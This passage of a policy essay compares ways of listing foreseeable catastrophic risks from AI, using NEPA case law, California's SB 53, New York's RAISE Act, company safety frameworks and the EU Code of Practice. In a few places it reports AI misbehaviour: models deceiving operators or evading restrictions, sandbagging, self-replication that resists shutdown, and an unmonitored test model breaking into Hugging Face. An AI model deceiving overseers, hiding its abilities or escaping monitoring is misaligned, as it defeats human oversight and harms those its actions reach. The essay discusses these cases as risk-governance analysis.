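Yost thought the proposed threshold would defeat the rule's purpose, because the analysis was most useful when a catastrophe was improbable. If a reactor had a 60% chance of melting down within ten years, he wrote, nobody in their right mind would build it, and no one would need a special analysis to see why. People keep reactors out of the middle of Washington because of what could happen, even though it probably would not. Under the proposed threshold, the Corps could have left the Galveston spill out of its statement. Even Masterman, who opposed mandatory worst case analysis, thought the proposal confused foreseeability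 with probability. The Council withdrew the proposal in February 1984.

In April 1986 the Council made final a rule that replaced the worst case requirement, which it said bred "endless hypothesis and speculation", with one based on credible evidence. An agency that could not obtain missing information now had to say what was missing, explain why it mattered, summarise the credible scientific evidence and evaluate the possible effects by methods that scientists generally accept. Under the regulation, "reasonably foreseeable" effects included catastrophes of low probability, provided that credible scientific evidence supported the analysis and that it did not rest on "pure conjecture" and fell within the "rule of reason".

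The evidence condition is looser than it sounds. The Council declined to define credible evidence narrowly, saying that "credible" meant capable of being believed and "scientific" meant the product of methodical study. It accepted theoretical approaches and expected agencies to rely often on ordinary professional practices such as literature searches and peer review. Agencies also had to report responsible opposing views, so they could not rely only on the study they preferred. A harm can meet the condition without having happened before, so a spill model and tide tables would be enough to list the loss of a supertanker in Galveston Bay, although no supertanker had ever sunk there.

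The ban on pure conjecture addresses a different problem. Someone can start from a credible study and then assume that the port will cause a spill, that the spill will ruin the fishing towns, and that the towns will elect a government that abolishes environmental law. Each step is possible, but no evidence connects them. The word "pure" matters because any forecast contains some conjecture.

Courts developed the rule of reason to keep impact statements useful. An agency need not discuss "remote and highly speculative consequences", but it also cannot refuse to forecast just because forecasting is hard. Yost's example was noise on an uninhabited island, a real effect that an impact statement need not discuss. The Council treated the evidence condition as part of the rule of reason, so the conditions overlap, and a far-fetched scenario will usually fail all of them.

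The new regulation's test measures how much people know about a risk, and only indirectly how big the risk is. A dam failure with a one-in-a-million chance passes if engineers have a sound model of it, while a fairly likely harm can fail if nobody has studied it. *Federal Agency Treatment of Uncertainty in Environmental Impact Statements*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, welcomed the regulation as a "qualitative probability threshold", but that description is misleading.

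The Supreme Court approved the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service wanted to allow a ski resort for 8,200 skiers in Washington State, a far less dangerous project than a dam on a fault line. According to the Justice Department's *Brief for the Petitioners*, the Service's study predicted that the local mule deer would lose 8 to 15% of their winter habitat to development on nearby private land. The Ninth Circuit held that if the Service could not get better information about the deer, it had to analyse the worst case, even though the Council on Environmental Quality had by then repealed that requirement. The Supreme Court reversed, holding that NEPA itself had never required worst case analysis. It also accepted the 1986 regulation as a reasonable replacement, because agencies still had to describe remote but severe harms and now had to base the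 description on scientific opinion.

### Attackers

Deliberate attacks are hard to assess with an evidence test because they depend on what somebody decides to do. Earlier courts mostly let agencies leave them out. Tsuda's *Administrative Bulkheads* describes a 1984 ruling that an agency approving plastic liquor bottles did not have to consider a criminal injecting poison through the plastic. In 1988 the Ninth Circuit let the Air Force build a radio network for use after a nuclear war without discussing the environmental effects of the war.

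The same court took a different view in *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2006), about a storage site for spent nuclear fuel in California. The Commission had refused to consider a terrorist attack on the site, arguing that an attack was too far removed from its decision and that nobody could calculate the risk. The judges noted that the government was spending heavily to prevent this kind of attack, which made it odd to call the danger speculative. They also held that an agency cannot dismiss a risk as "unquantifiable", because it can examine an attack's effects without knowing the precise probability.

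Three years later, in a case about relicensing the Oyster Creek reactor in New Jersey, the Third Circuit ruled the other way. It borrowed proximate cause from negligence law and held that relicensing a reactor was not closely enough connected to a terrorist's decision to attack it. The Commission has since followed the Ninth Circuit only within that court's territory, so whether a terrorist attack counts as an environmental effect has depended on where the facility is.

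The Ninth Circuit's approach is better for a risk list. The Third Circuit was asking who should be held responsible for an attack, which is a sensible question after a disaster but doesn't justify ignoring the risk beforehand. Its reasoning would also remove most AI misuse from a developer's list, since a thief who uses a model to break a bank's encryption is as much an outsider as a terrorist. That result would conflict with the AI guidance that directs developers to identify foreseeable misuse.

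### Black holes in court

In 2008 Walter Wagner and Luis Sancho sued in Hawaii to stop American support for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at the European laboratory CERN, arguing that it might create a black hole or a form of matter that would consume the Earth. Wagner had already sued without success over a smaller collider in New York. The Hawaii court dismissed the new case because the American contribution, less than a tenth of the cost, did not make the collider a major federal action under NEPA. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in 2010 because a speculative fear of future harm did not give Wagner standing to sue.

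American judges therefore never applied the 1986 test to a risk of the world ending. Germany's Constitutional Court came closer in 2010, when it rejected a complaint from a woman who wanted her government to intervene at CERN. It held that a complainant must explain coherently how a harm could happen, even if the possible harm is enormous, and that general distrust of established physics is not such an explanation.

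CERN's physicists did have evidence that the collider was safe. Their 2008 safety review argued that cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years, the equivalent of about 100,000 runs of the collider's whole experimental programme, without destroying the planet. An evidence test can therefore rule out an unprecedented risk as well as confirm one. But the evidence came from people who wanted the machine switched on. In *The Black Hole Case* (2009), the law professor Eric Johnson suggested that judges who cannot follow the physics could still ask whether the physicists had a stake in the answer and how often their reasons for confidence had changed. The same questions would be useful for AI, where the developer usually runs the tests.

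### What is left of the NEPA test

Congress wrote the phrase into NEPA itself in 2023 but did not define it. An impact statement must now cover the "reasonably foreseeable environmental effects" of the proposed action. Under the same amendments, an agency deciding how full a review a project needs has to do new research only if the research is essential to a reasoned choice and the cost and delay are not unreasonable.

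The 1986 test lasted through several rewrites of the regulations. But in January 2025, President Trump withdrew the order under which the Council had issued binding regulations. The Council removed all of them effective 11 April 2025 and made the removal final in January 2026. Each federal agency now follows its own procedures, and the test's wording binds an agency only if those procedures repeat it.

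In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), the Supreme Court gave agencies more freedom to decide what their impact statements cover. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah. A lower court had faulted the agency's review for covering too little of the extra drilling and refining that the railway would encourage. The justices unanimously reversed. The Court held that the agency did not have to study the effects of separate projects, even if those effects were foreseeable, and that courts must defer substantially to an agency's judgment about how far to look. *Methow Valley* still stands, so no one can demand a worst case analysis. But the ruling has weakened the other half of the 1986 bargain, the firm duty to discuss a remote catastrophe when there is good evidence for it.

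### Narayanan and Kapoor on estimates of extinction

The best-known version of the evidence view in AI policy comes from the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), they ask what could justify a figure such as "a 5% chance that AI causes human extinction". Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid strike from physics and crater counts. Neither method works for AI extinction, because there is no record of similar species building AI and no comparable theory of AI. That leaves personal judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider little more than feelings expressed as numbers.

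Supporters of an evidence requirement point to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3% and the median superforecaster, a person with an excellent record on other questions, put it at 0.38%. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. A good record elsewhere may not help much, because the usual scoring methods hardly measure skill at very small probabilities. Suppose the score is the square of the error, so that a forecaster who is certain and wrong loses 1 point. If the event does not happen, a forecaster who said 1% loses 0.0001 points and one who said one in a million loses practically nothing, so their scores are almost the same even though their estimates differ by a factor of 10,000.

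Narayanan and Kapoor developed the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they call a risk speculative if the true risk might be zero and further research could show that it is. Their example is the asteroid 2024 YR4, which in early 2025 seemed to have about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until better measurements ruled this out. They contrast it with nuclear war, where more observation would not bring the risk to zero. They put a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI in the same class as the asteroid and consider it the most speculative danger they discuss. They still favour government action on it, including research to reduce the uncertainty and policies such as stronger cyber defences that help whether the risk is large or nil.

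One reply is that nobody can avoid estimating, since a government that does nothing about extinction risk is in effect estimating that the risk is too small to act on. *In Continued Defense of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), by the blogger Scott Alexander, defends putting numbers on one-off events because a number is more informative than "unlikely" and some forecasters have good records on such questions. In *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objected to putting "speculative" risks in a separate class with lower priority.

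The asteroid 2024 YR4 supports the case for listing uncertain risks more than it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's position. NASA kept it on its public table of impact risks while an impact was still uncertain, observed it with telescopes, and lowered the rating as measurements came in. NASA was right to list it, even though the true risk was probably zero all along.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue persuasively that a regulator should not set the strictness of a law by whether the experts' median is 3% or 0.38%. But an unreliable probability is a poor reason to leave a harm off a list, as the Ninth Circuit recognized in the spent fuel case. Theft by AI-assisted codebreaking would pass the 1986 test today because laboratory tests have found the weaknesses, even though nobody can say how likely the theft is. Loss of human control over AI is a harder case. Experiments in which models deceive their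 operators or evade restrictions are credible evidence of a hazard, and would support listing an agent's escape from monitoring. The further steps to extinction depend much more on argument, so someone applying the 1986 test strictly could list the escape without listing extinction.

### Evidence that nobody has paid for

An evidence test favors risks that are easy to study. Researchers go where there are data and grants, and both tend to follow the last disaster. Tsuda recounts the criticism of the federal agency that oversaw offshore drilling before the Deepwater Horizon blowout of 2010. According to the critics, its officials concentrated on hurricanes after Hurricane Katrina and gave too little weight to a deepwater blowout, with which they had less experience. Someone reading their files would have found plenty of credible evidence about hurricanes rather than about the blowout that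 happened.

Fogleman saw a related weakness in the 1986 regulation as soon as it appeared. The regulation let the agency that wanted the project decide which evidence was credible. If the agency found no credible evidence, it could largely comply by admitting that information was missing and explaining why that mattered. The herbicide dispute shows how this might work. The Bureau, which wanted to spray, had read the few studies suggesting harm to health and judged them unscientific, perhaps correctly.

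Defenders of the test can answer that the regulation never allowed an agency to simply wait for evidence. An agency first had to obtain essential information unless the cost was exorbitant, and the Council kept that standard in 1986 after critics protested a proposal to soften it. Under such a duty, a lack of studies is a reason to commission one. This is a good answer, but it does not help when the missing research is beyond current science, as it was for the herbicides. The strength of the duty also depends on how willing courts are to enforce it.

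After Deepwater Horizon and the Fukushima reactor meltdowns in 2011, some environmentalists and scholars wanted the worst case rule back. Aagaard (2012), in *A Functional Approach to Risks and Uncertainties Under NEPA*, argued against them. He thought the worst case was often unclear, since some cases must be too unlikely to examine, and that environmental planning involves too many uncertainties to analyze a worst case for each. He also expected agencies and their opponents to fight over the choice of scenario. He preferred that agencies decide how much attention to give each risk based on its probability, severity and uncertainty. That is sensible advice for a conscientious agency, but a reluctant one could use this discretion to avoid examining risks closely.

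Tsuda's more original proposal is to sort risks by how far the damage could spread. He argues that both of the main tests courts use under NEPA, one based on causation and the other on probability multiplied by harm, require agencies to project the future from past experience, and that agencies do this badly. One study of 225 impact statements from the 1970s found an average error of more than 50% in their population forecasts. His "bulkhead rule" is named after the walls that keep a hole in one part of a ship's hull from flooding the rest. Any plausible harm to a natural system beyond the local area would automatically fall within the review, and the agency would have to presume it significant unless it could rationally explain why it was not. Local harms would stay under the ordinary tests, so agencies could learn from small mistakes without risking large ones.

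Tsuda supports this with NEPA's instruction to consider the "worldwide and long-range character of environmental problems" and the principle that people owe more care when more lives are at stake. He admits that agencies would abandon some worthwhile projects and that public alarm could exaggerate some dangers. No court has adopted the rule, and none is likely to after *Seven County*.

Tsuda's rule would still fix much of what is wrong with a pure evidence test for writing a risk list, though. A developer would need evidence to take a harm off the list if it could spread across a country, while a contained harm would be added only if somebody had evidence for it. The rule still depends on the word "plausible" to exclude the household agent that learned chemistry from recipes, and Tsuda does not say how much support a harm needs to qualify. He also excludes harms that result from another person's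 wrongdoing. A developer would have to drop that exception, or the list would again omit theft by AI-assisted codebreaking.

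## The case for a short, fixed list of risks

Tsuda's rule would leave each developer to decide, harm by harm, what is plausible. Supporters of a short, fixed list would rather settle that once, in public, before anyone trains the model. A legislature or a company names a few severe harms, the developer tests for and guards against them, and other laws deal with the rest.

The argument for a short, fixed list is mostly practical. A team that must consider every foreseeable risk of a general-purpose model never knows when it has finished. If the list names a specific risk, such as expert-level help with biological weapons, the team can hire virologists, write a test and choose a threshold months before release. Outsiders can also check the work more easily, because they can compare companies that test for the same harm. California's legislature gave a similar reason for passing SB 53. It found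 that not all developers were reporting consistently or sufficiently, and called for mandatory reports to a common standard.

A short list also stops mild risks from taking attention away from severe ones. A safety team with 300 risks to cover will probably write a page on each, and so treat pandemics in about as much depth as rude chatbots.

A fixed list also leaves courts less to guess at. The judges in *Hughes* and *Doughty* had to decide after the accident how broadly to describe a burn. Under SB 53, only the state's Attorney General can sue, for penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Courts would usually have to decide whether a company published its safety framework, followed it and reported incidents on time, and few of those questions depend on how strange the accident was.

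Modest laws are also easier to pass. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required outside audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. Its successor, which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described as "much narrower", dropped both requirements and passed the state Senate 37 to 0.

### California's definition, piece by piece

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archived copy of the enacted text, shows how much work the definition of "catastrophic risk" does. A risk has to meet every condition in it. (The explainer Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the size of the harm and the named conduct as if either would do, which would make the law far broader than it is.)

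The word "material" excludes risks too slight to matter. The Act defines neither "material" nor "foreseeable" and gives no probability for either, so even this fixed list begins with a standard.

The definition next covers risk from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model, which includes a model stolen from a server and one that only the company's own staff use. The term "frontier model" excludes any model below the Act's computing threshold. The whistleblower chapter uses the wider term "foundation model," which has no such threshold. The law therefore protects a safety employee who warns of a catastrophe from one of the company's smaller models, even though the Act doesn't require the company to assess that model.

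The model must "materially contribute" to the harm. It does not have to be the only cause, but trivial help, such as correcting the spelling in a terrorist's list of supplies, would not count.

The definition also sets numerical thresholds. An attack that kills 50 people and injures nobody else falls outside it, but a 51st death would bring it in. The $1 billion test covers intangible property but not a fall in the value of shares. If hackers steal $300 million from a bank and its shares lose $20 billion, only the $300 million counts.

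"Single incident" is harder to apply. Suppose a model acting without human supervision defrauds 400,000 people of $3,000 each, or $1.2 billion in all. A prosecutor would call the fraud one incident, and the developer would call it 400,000. The Act does not define "incident", so the two sides can still argue about how generally to describe a harm, which the definition was supposed to prevent.

The named conduct removes the most. Three routes to harm count:

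- The model gives expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. This leaves out help at the level of a school textbook, and any help with ordinary explosives, however many people the bomb kills.
- With no meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. This leaves out attacks that a person directs, as in the encryption case, and crimes that are not named. A model that rigged an election would count only if it did so by one of the listed means, such as hacking.
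- The model evades the control of its developer or user. This leaves out disasters caused by a model that nobody has lost control of.

This list covers accidents poorly. If a faulty update made the household agent from the stove case turn on ten thousand stoves in one night, killing 60 people, a negligence court would readily call those deaths a foreseeable kind of harm. Yet they would probably fall outside SB 53. The agent would not have built a weapon or committed murder, which requires a guilty state of mind, and it is doubtful that a mere malfunction would count as having "evaded control."

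Three exclusions follow the main definition. The first covers information that anyone can already find in a substantially similar form from "a source other than a foundation model", so a developer cannot excuse its model by showing that a rival's model provides the same information. The second covers lawful activity of the federal government, such as military use. The third covers harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm, which repeats a condition in the main definition.

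The committee explained the choice of routes by "marginal risk", meaning the danger a model adds to what search engines and other older tools already made possible. According to its analysis, each route represents something that used to take an expert. That is a good reason to list biological weapons and cyberattacks, but assault never required much expertise, and evading a developer's control was not a human skill. The committee's other reason, that models can now act with little or no human prompting, fits these two better.

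Bargaining also shaped the list. The committee recorded that legislators added the exclusions for public information, share prices and federal activity to answer the bill's opponents. In the same analysis, the committee discussed job losses, mass persuasion and damage to democracy at some length and called their possible implications "profound", but the definition includes none of them.

The Act also provides no routine way to add risks to the list. California's Department of Technology must advise the legislature by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, on whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It does not have to review the definition of "catastrophic risk". Legislators can amend that definition at any time, but nobody is required to tell them that it needs amending.

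### New York's change of wording

New York's RAISE Act originally used different wording. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered "critical harm", which had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. Read literally, that requirement would exclude nearly every catastrophe in this field, since few people think that any particular release will probably kill hundreds. Yost found the same mistake in the proposed threshold for environmental reviews.

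Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amended Act replaces the term with "catastrophic risk", using California's figures and the same three routes. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes the two states' definitions as the same. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, Governor Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

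This is where a fixed list helps developers most, because one set of tests will serve both states. But IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* notes that a new office in New York's financial regulator can make rules to implement the Act. SB 53 gives no California office such a general power, so New York's officials might be the first to explain what a "material" risk or a "single incident" is.

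### OpenAI's five criteria

Companies also write their own lists, and OpenAI is unusually open about how it chose the entries in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). It fully tracks a capability only if the resulting risk meets five criteria, which OpenAI says are partly based on Meta's framework.

The risk must be *plausible*, meaning that someone can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm. This excludes the household agent that learned chemistry from recipes, as well as the general worry that a very intelligent system will do something terrible that nobody can describe.

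For OpenAI to list a risk, it must be *measurable*, so that tests of the model closely track the potential for harm. In 2025, OpenAI left out autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself, resists shutdown and gathers resources, because it thought its account of how the harm would happen was not yet mature enough. It also took nuclear weapons off the main list, partly because no one can fully study their development outside a classified setting.

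The risk must be *severe*, which for OpenAI means that it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or do economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. A model that stole $5 billion without supervision would meet California's threshold but fall far short of OpenAI's.

The risk must be *net new*, meaning that people could not already cause the outcome with the tools of about 2021. Ordinary phishing fails this test. Phishing on a scale or at a price that no criminal could manage before might pass, because OpenAI compares the scale, the attacker and the cost as well as the type of harm. Fixing the baseline in 2021 is sensible because if each new model were compared only with last year's, it would add only a little risk, and none might ever qualify.

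Finally, the harm must be *instantaneous or irremediable*, meaning that people feel it at once or that no feasible response can put it right. A slow decline in the quality of schoolchildren's writing would not meet this condition, since teachers could notice it and respond.

Three areas met the criteria in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The last fits slightly awkwardly, because OpenAI describes the danger as an acceleration of AI research with "hard-to-predict" harmful consequences, which is some way from a clear causal pathway. I don't think this makes including it a mistake, but it shows that OpenAI applied its criteria with some discretion.

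OpenAI has a second list below the main one, called "Research Categories", for which it promises to develop better threat models and tests. The list contains autonomous replication, nuclear and radiological threats, long-range autonomy, sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test) and the undermining of safeguards. A model that reaches the "High" level in a tracked area needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" needs them even during development. For research categories, by contrast, the framework mostly sets out "potential" responses.

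### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind starts from the main foreseeable paths to severe harm and works back to the minimum capability a model would need to follow each one. The risk lists in its Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of February 2026 overlap a good deal, but each includes risks the other omits.

| Kind of risk | Anthropic, February 2026 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 |
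|---|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Chemical and biological weapons, with separate entries for known and novel ones | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| Cyberattacks | No separate category | Listed |
| Manipulation | No separate category | Listed, for models that could substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |
| Automated research | Research in key fields, where rapid progress could threaten international security | AI research and development |
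| A model acting against its overseers | Sabotage by a model that people rely on heavily and trust with sensitive access | Reasoning that could help a model undermine human control, with an approach still in development |

Anthropic tests its models' hacking skills even though hacking isn't on its list, so the omission has less effect on what the company looks for than on what it has promised in advance to do about the results.

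### A fixed entry under pressure

OpenAI's 2025 framework described the Critical level for cybersecurity as a model that, given tools, could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI concluded that its forthcoming model Astra might have reached that level. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company paused about two weeks of training and put its largest run on hold. On 1 September OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first of its models to meet the threshold. OpenAI had settled more than a year earlier whether cyberattacks belonged on the list and how much skill was too much, so nobody had to argue about either point that summer.

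A longer list would not have corrected the mistake behind the other event in Constantin's report, though that event looks worse for the short list. During testing, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was not monitoring the model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, it had underestimated what the model could do. In the cybersecurity entry of its 2025 framework, OpenAI had already warned that a model able to get around sandboxes and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. It now monitors its most capable training runs, which takes roughly 20% more computing.

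OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the framework because it no longer fits the systems the company builds. Most of the framework dates from December 2023. Even a list that works needs replacing fairly often, and a company can do that more easily than a legislature can.

### Risks without a test, and harms without a date

"Measurable" is the weakest of OpenAI's criteria. Whether a good test exists depends on how much work researchers have done and has little to do with how dangerous the capability is. Sandbagging illustrates the problem, because a model that hides its abilities spoils the measurements that the rest of the list depends on. When the framework appeared, Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* objected that OpenAI was downgrading and excluding key risk areas.

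OpenAI's defenders can reply that nobody can check whether a developer has respected a threshold that can't be measured, and that the second list exists to produce the missing tests. This is a fair reason to treat such a risk differently, but a poor reason to ask less of the developer. The framework offers a better approach where sandbagging is a concern: it suggests assuming a cautious upper bound on the model's true capabilities. A developer could likewise assume that a model has other capabilities it cannot yet test well, until there is good evidence that it does not.

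The short list also leaves out gradual harm. The "single incident" requirement in California's SB 53 excludes both a chatbot that for years encourages one user a week to kill themselves and a slow loss of control as companies hand more decisions to agents. Supporters of the short list answer that gradual harms leave time for ordinary regulation and that other laws still apply. SB 53 states that its duties are "cumulative" with those under other laws, so the families of the chatbot's users could still sue for negligence.

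That answer is convincing for harms that people can notice and reverse, but it fails for slow, permanent ones. OpenAI's wording is better than California's for those harms, because "instantaneous *or* irremediable" can include a gradual harm that nobody can undo, while "single incident" excludes it.

### Who holds the pen

A company that writes its own list of risks also decides what its safeguards have to cover. OpenAI, for example, tracked persuasion under the earlier version of its framework but removed it in April 2025, explaining that it did not fit the new criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions from society at large. OpenAI included it again, as "harmful manipulation", in its *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), which it published on 28 May 2026 to show how it meets legal requirements. That document also covers cyber offence, weapons and loss of control,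 and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names the same four risks.

So an outside author can restore a risk that a company has taken out, but the restored entry, manipulation, has little detail. The document sets out three tiers of capability for each of the other risks and none for this one. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. OpenAI may be right that monitoring works better for influence campaigns, but a regulator can check very little against an entry like that.

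The *Preparedness Framework* also allows OpenAI to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. To do so, OpenAI must announce the change, stay more protective than the other developer, and conclude from its own assessment that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

SB 53 deals with part of this problem by requiring a large developer's framework to address catastrophic risk as the state defines it, rather than letting the developer choose which risks to cover. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In the comments on *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, one reader worried that this would encourage companies to avoid the subject, and another replied that they must publish their risk assessments anyway. The reply holds only for risks on the list, because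 a company can stay silent about any other risk without breaching the Act.

The Act also leaves each developer to define its own thresholds and choose its own mitigations, and then penalises it for breaking the framework it wrote. This gives developers an incentive to promise less. Legislators could remove that incentive by writing the thresholds into the statute, but they would then have to revise them about as often as OpenAI revises its own.

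## The case for a broad list that stays open

Supporters of a broad list think a short one gives its drafters too much power. The law protects people's health, safety and rights in general, so in their view nobody should leave out a whole class of serious, foreseeable harm because it is hard to test for. They argue that a person who loses a job because of a biased model deserves as much protection as one who loses savings to a hacker. They want the developer to look for every risk that meets a general description, and to look again as the model and its uses change.

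The main trial of this idea is the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. Independent experts drafted it for the European Commission between October 2024 and July 2025. The Code is voluntary and offers one way to comply with the AI Act. Most companies that build the most advanced models have signed it, according to a European Commission Q&A page (2026).

### A narrow definition and a wide recital

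The duty behind the Code is an open one. Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources". The European Commission reprinted the definition of systemic risk, Article 3(65), in the Code's second draft. It has these parts:

- The risk is "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". These are capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models.
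- It has "a significant impact on the Union market". The impact may come from the models' reach, or from "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.
- It "can be propagated at scale across the value chain", which means it can pass from one model into the many products that other firms build on it.

Foreseeability appears only in the second part, as one of two ways to satisfy it.

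Recital 110, in the Act's preamble, suggests a much wider range of harms, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes, disinformation, loss of privacy, and harmful bias and discrimination. *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* (Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris, 2025) traces this text almost entirely to the Hiroshima Code of Conduct, an international code for developers of advanced AI. Caroli had worked on the Act as a European Parliament staff member.

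A recital helps people interpret a law but does not bind them. People who rely on the definition's opening words will therefore want a shorter list than people who rely on the recital, and the Code's drafters heard from both groups.

### Six named risks, then five, then four

Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dates the three drafts to 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025. The final text followed in July.

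| Text | Risks that every signatory must assess | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | Signatories "may identify" more |
| Second draft | The same, with automated research now part of "loss of human oversight" | Signatories "commit to considering" a further list, including privacy and major accidents |
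| Third draft | The same, without discrimination | Signatories select any other systemic risk they can reasonably foresee, if it is specific to high-impact capabilities |
| Final text | The same four as in the third draft | Signatories search across five broad types of risk, then filter the results |

Critics described the third draft as a retreat, and on discrimination it plainly was. For risks that no draft had named, however, its wording was in one respect stronger than the first draft's. The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) left the search for such risks entirely to the signatory, while the third draft used the word "shall", although with conditions.

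The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* focuses its list on risks specific to the most advanced capabilities. It describes some of the omitted risks as serious but "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". It also says that leaving room for additional risks would avoid locking in too small a set.

Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors wrote that the draft had made rights risks "optional", and they quoted a drafters' note as proof. The note is weak evidence because it concerns risk tiers, the levels a provider sets to judge whether a risk is acceptable, rather than whether to assess the risk at all.

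The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, argued in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the draft gave providers several chances to leave out rights risks. The draft put these risks in an appendix headed "for potential consideration", and a provider had to select one only after finding it both foreseeable and specific to high-impact capabilities. Outside assessors had to examine only the risks the provider had selected, so they had no duty to look for any it had omitted.

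In a joint letter published by CDT (2025), civil society groups warned that if a provider never selected a risk, it could argue that it had nothing to share about that risk with the European firms building on its model.

### The negotiators' letter

In late March 2025, politicians who had negotiated the AI Act wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for it. They included Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, Carme Artigas, who had negotiated for the member states, and others from parties ranging from the centre-right to the Greens. They objected that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become "entirely voluntary", which they said they had never agreed to, and asked her to reject the Code if necessary.

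Their main argument was that the drafters had merged two questions. The first is which models the strictest duties cover, and a model's capabilities or reach can determine that. The second is which risks the provider of a covered model must assess. The negotiators' answer was all systemic risks, whether or not they come from the model's most advanced skills.

Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues gave the example of R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Based on DeepSeek's statements, R1 falls below the Act's computing threshold, but the EU's AI Office could still designate it, partly because of its number of users. Under the third draft, DeepSeek could then have signed the Code and ignored harmful bias, even though bias matters more when more people use a model.

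The letter is good evidence of what the negotiators wanted but weaker evidence of what they enacted, because Article 3(65) attaches the words "specific to the high-impact capabilities" to the risk and not to the model. But the drafters' reading also has a problem, because Recital 110 gives bias and privacy as examples of systemic risk, and it would be odd if the Act's own examples could hardly ever qualify.

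### Reasons for narrowing

When the chairs who led the drafting finished, they again defended the narrow reading. Their statement, published with the final text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, says the core of the definition is that a risk must be specific to the most advanced capabilities. They had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies and wanted the Commission to enforce it only for risks at the frontier. They also feared that the computing threshold would soon cover hundreds of models, and a long list is harder to justify if it does.

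Lazaro Cabrera and colleagues report that a participant at a workshop on the draft spoke of reducing requirements so that Europe would not miss out on AI innovation. Some critics thought even four named risks were too many. Hugging Face complained in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the third draft had kept two of the most problematic categories while weakening transparency.

The drafters' best practical argument was that other laws already cover the omitted risks. CDT went through those laws and found gaps in each:

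- The AI Act's rules for high-risk uses apply to finished systems. A system built on a powerful model may not count as high-risk, and a firm that buys access to a model often cannot repair it.
- The General Data Protection Regulation covers personal data, but regulators decide case by case whether it applies to a given model.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
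- The Digital Markets Act covers designated "gatekeepers" and requires no assessment of risks to fundamental rights.

The third draft left sexual images made without consent to the secondary list, and a later case has tested the argument. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into X under the Digital Services Act, after manipulated sexual images and possible child abuse material from its Grok tool appeared on the platform. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports the case and a new ban, in force since 2 December 2026, on AI systems that generate such material. So the EU did respond through other laws. But the investigation came after the images had spread, and was possible because X runs a very large platform as well as an AI tool. A company that only sells access to a model could do the same damage without falling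 under the Digital Services Act.

### What the final text requires

Under Measure 2.1 of the final Code, a signatory works through a fixed sequence:

1. It compiles a list of risks that "could stem from the model and be systemic". It bases this list on the five types in Appendix 1.1, which are risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole.
2. It analyses each risk's nature, using Appendix 1.2, and its sources, using Appendix 1.3.
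3. It decides from that analysis which risks are systemic.
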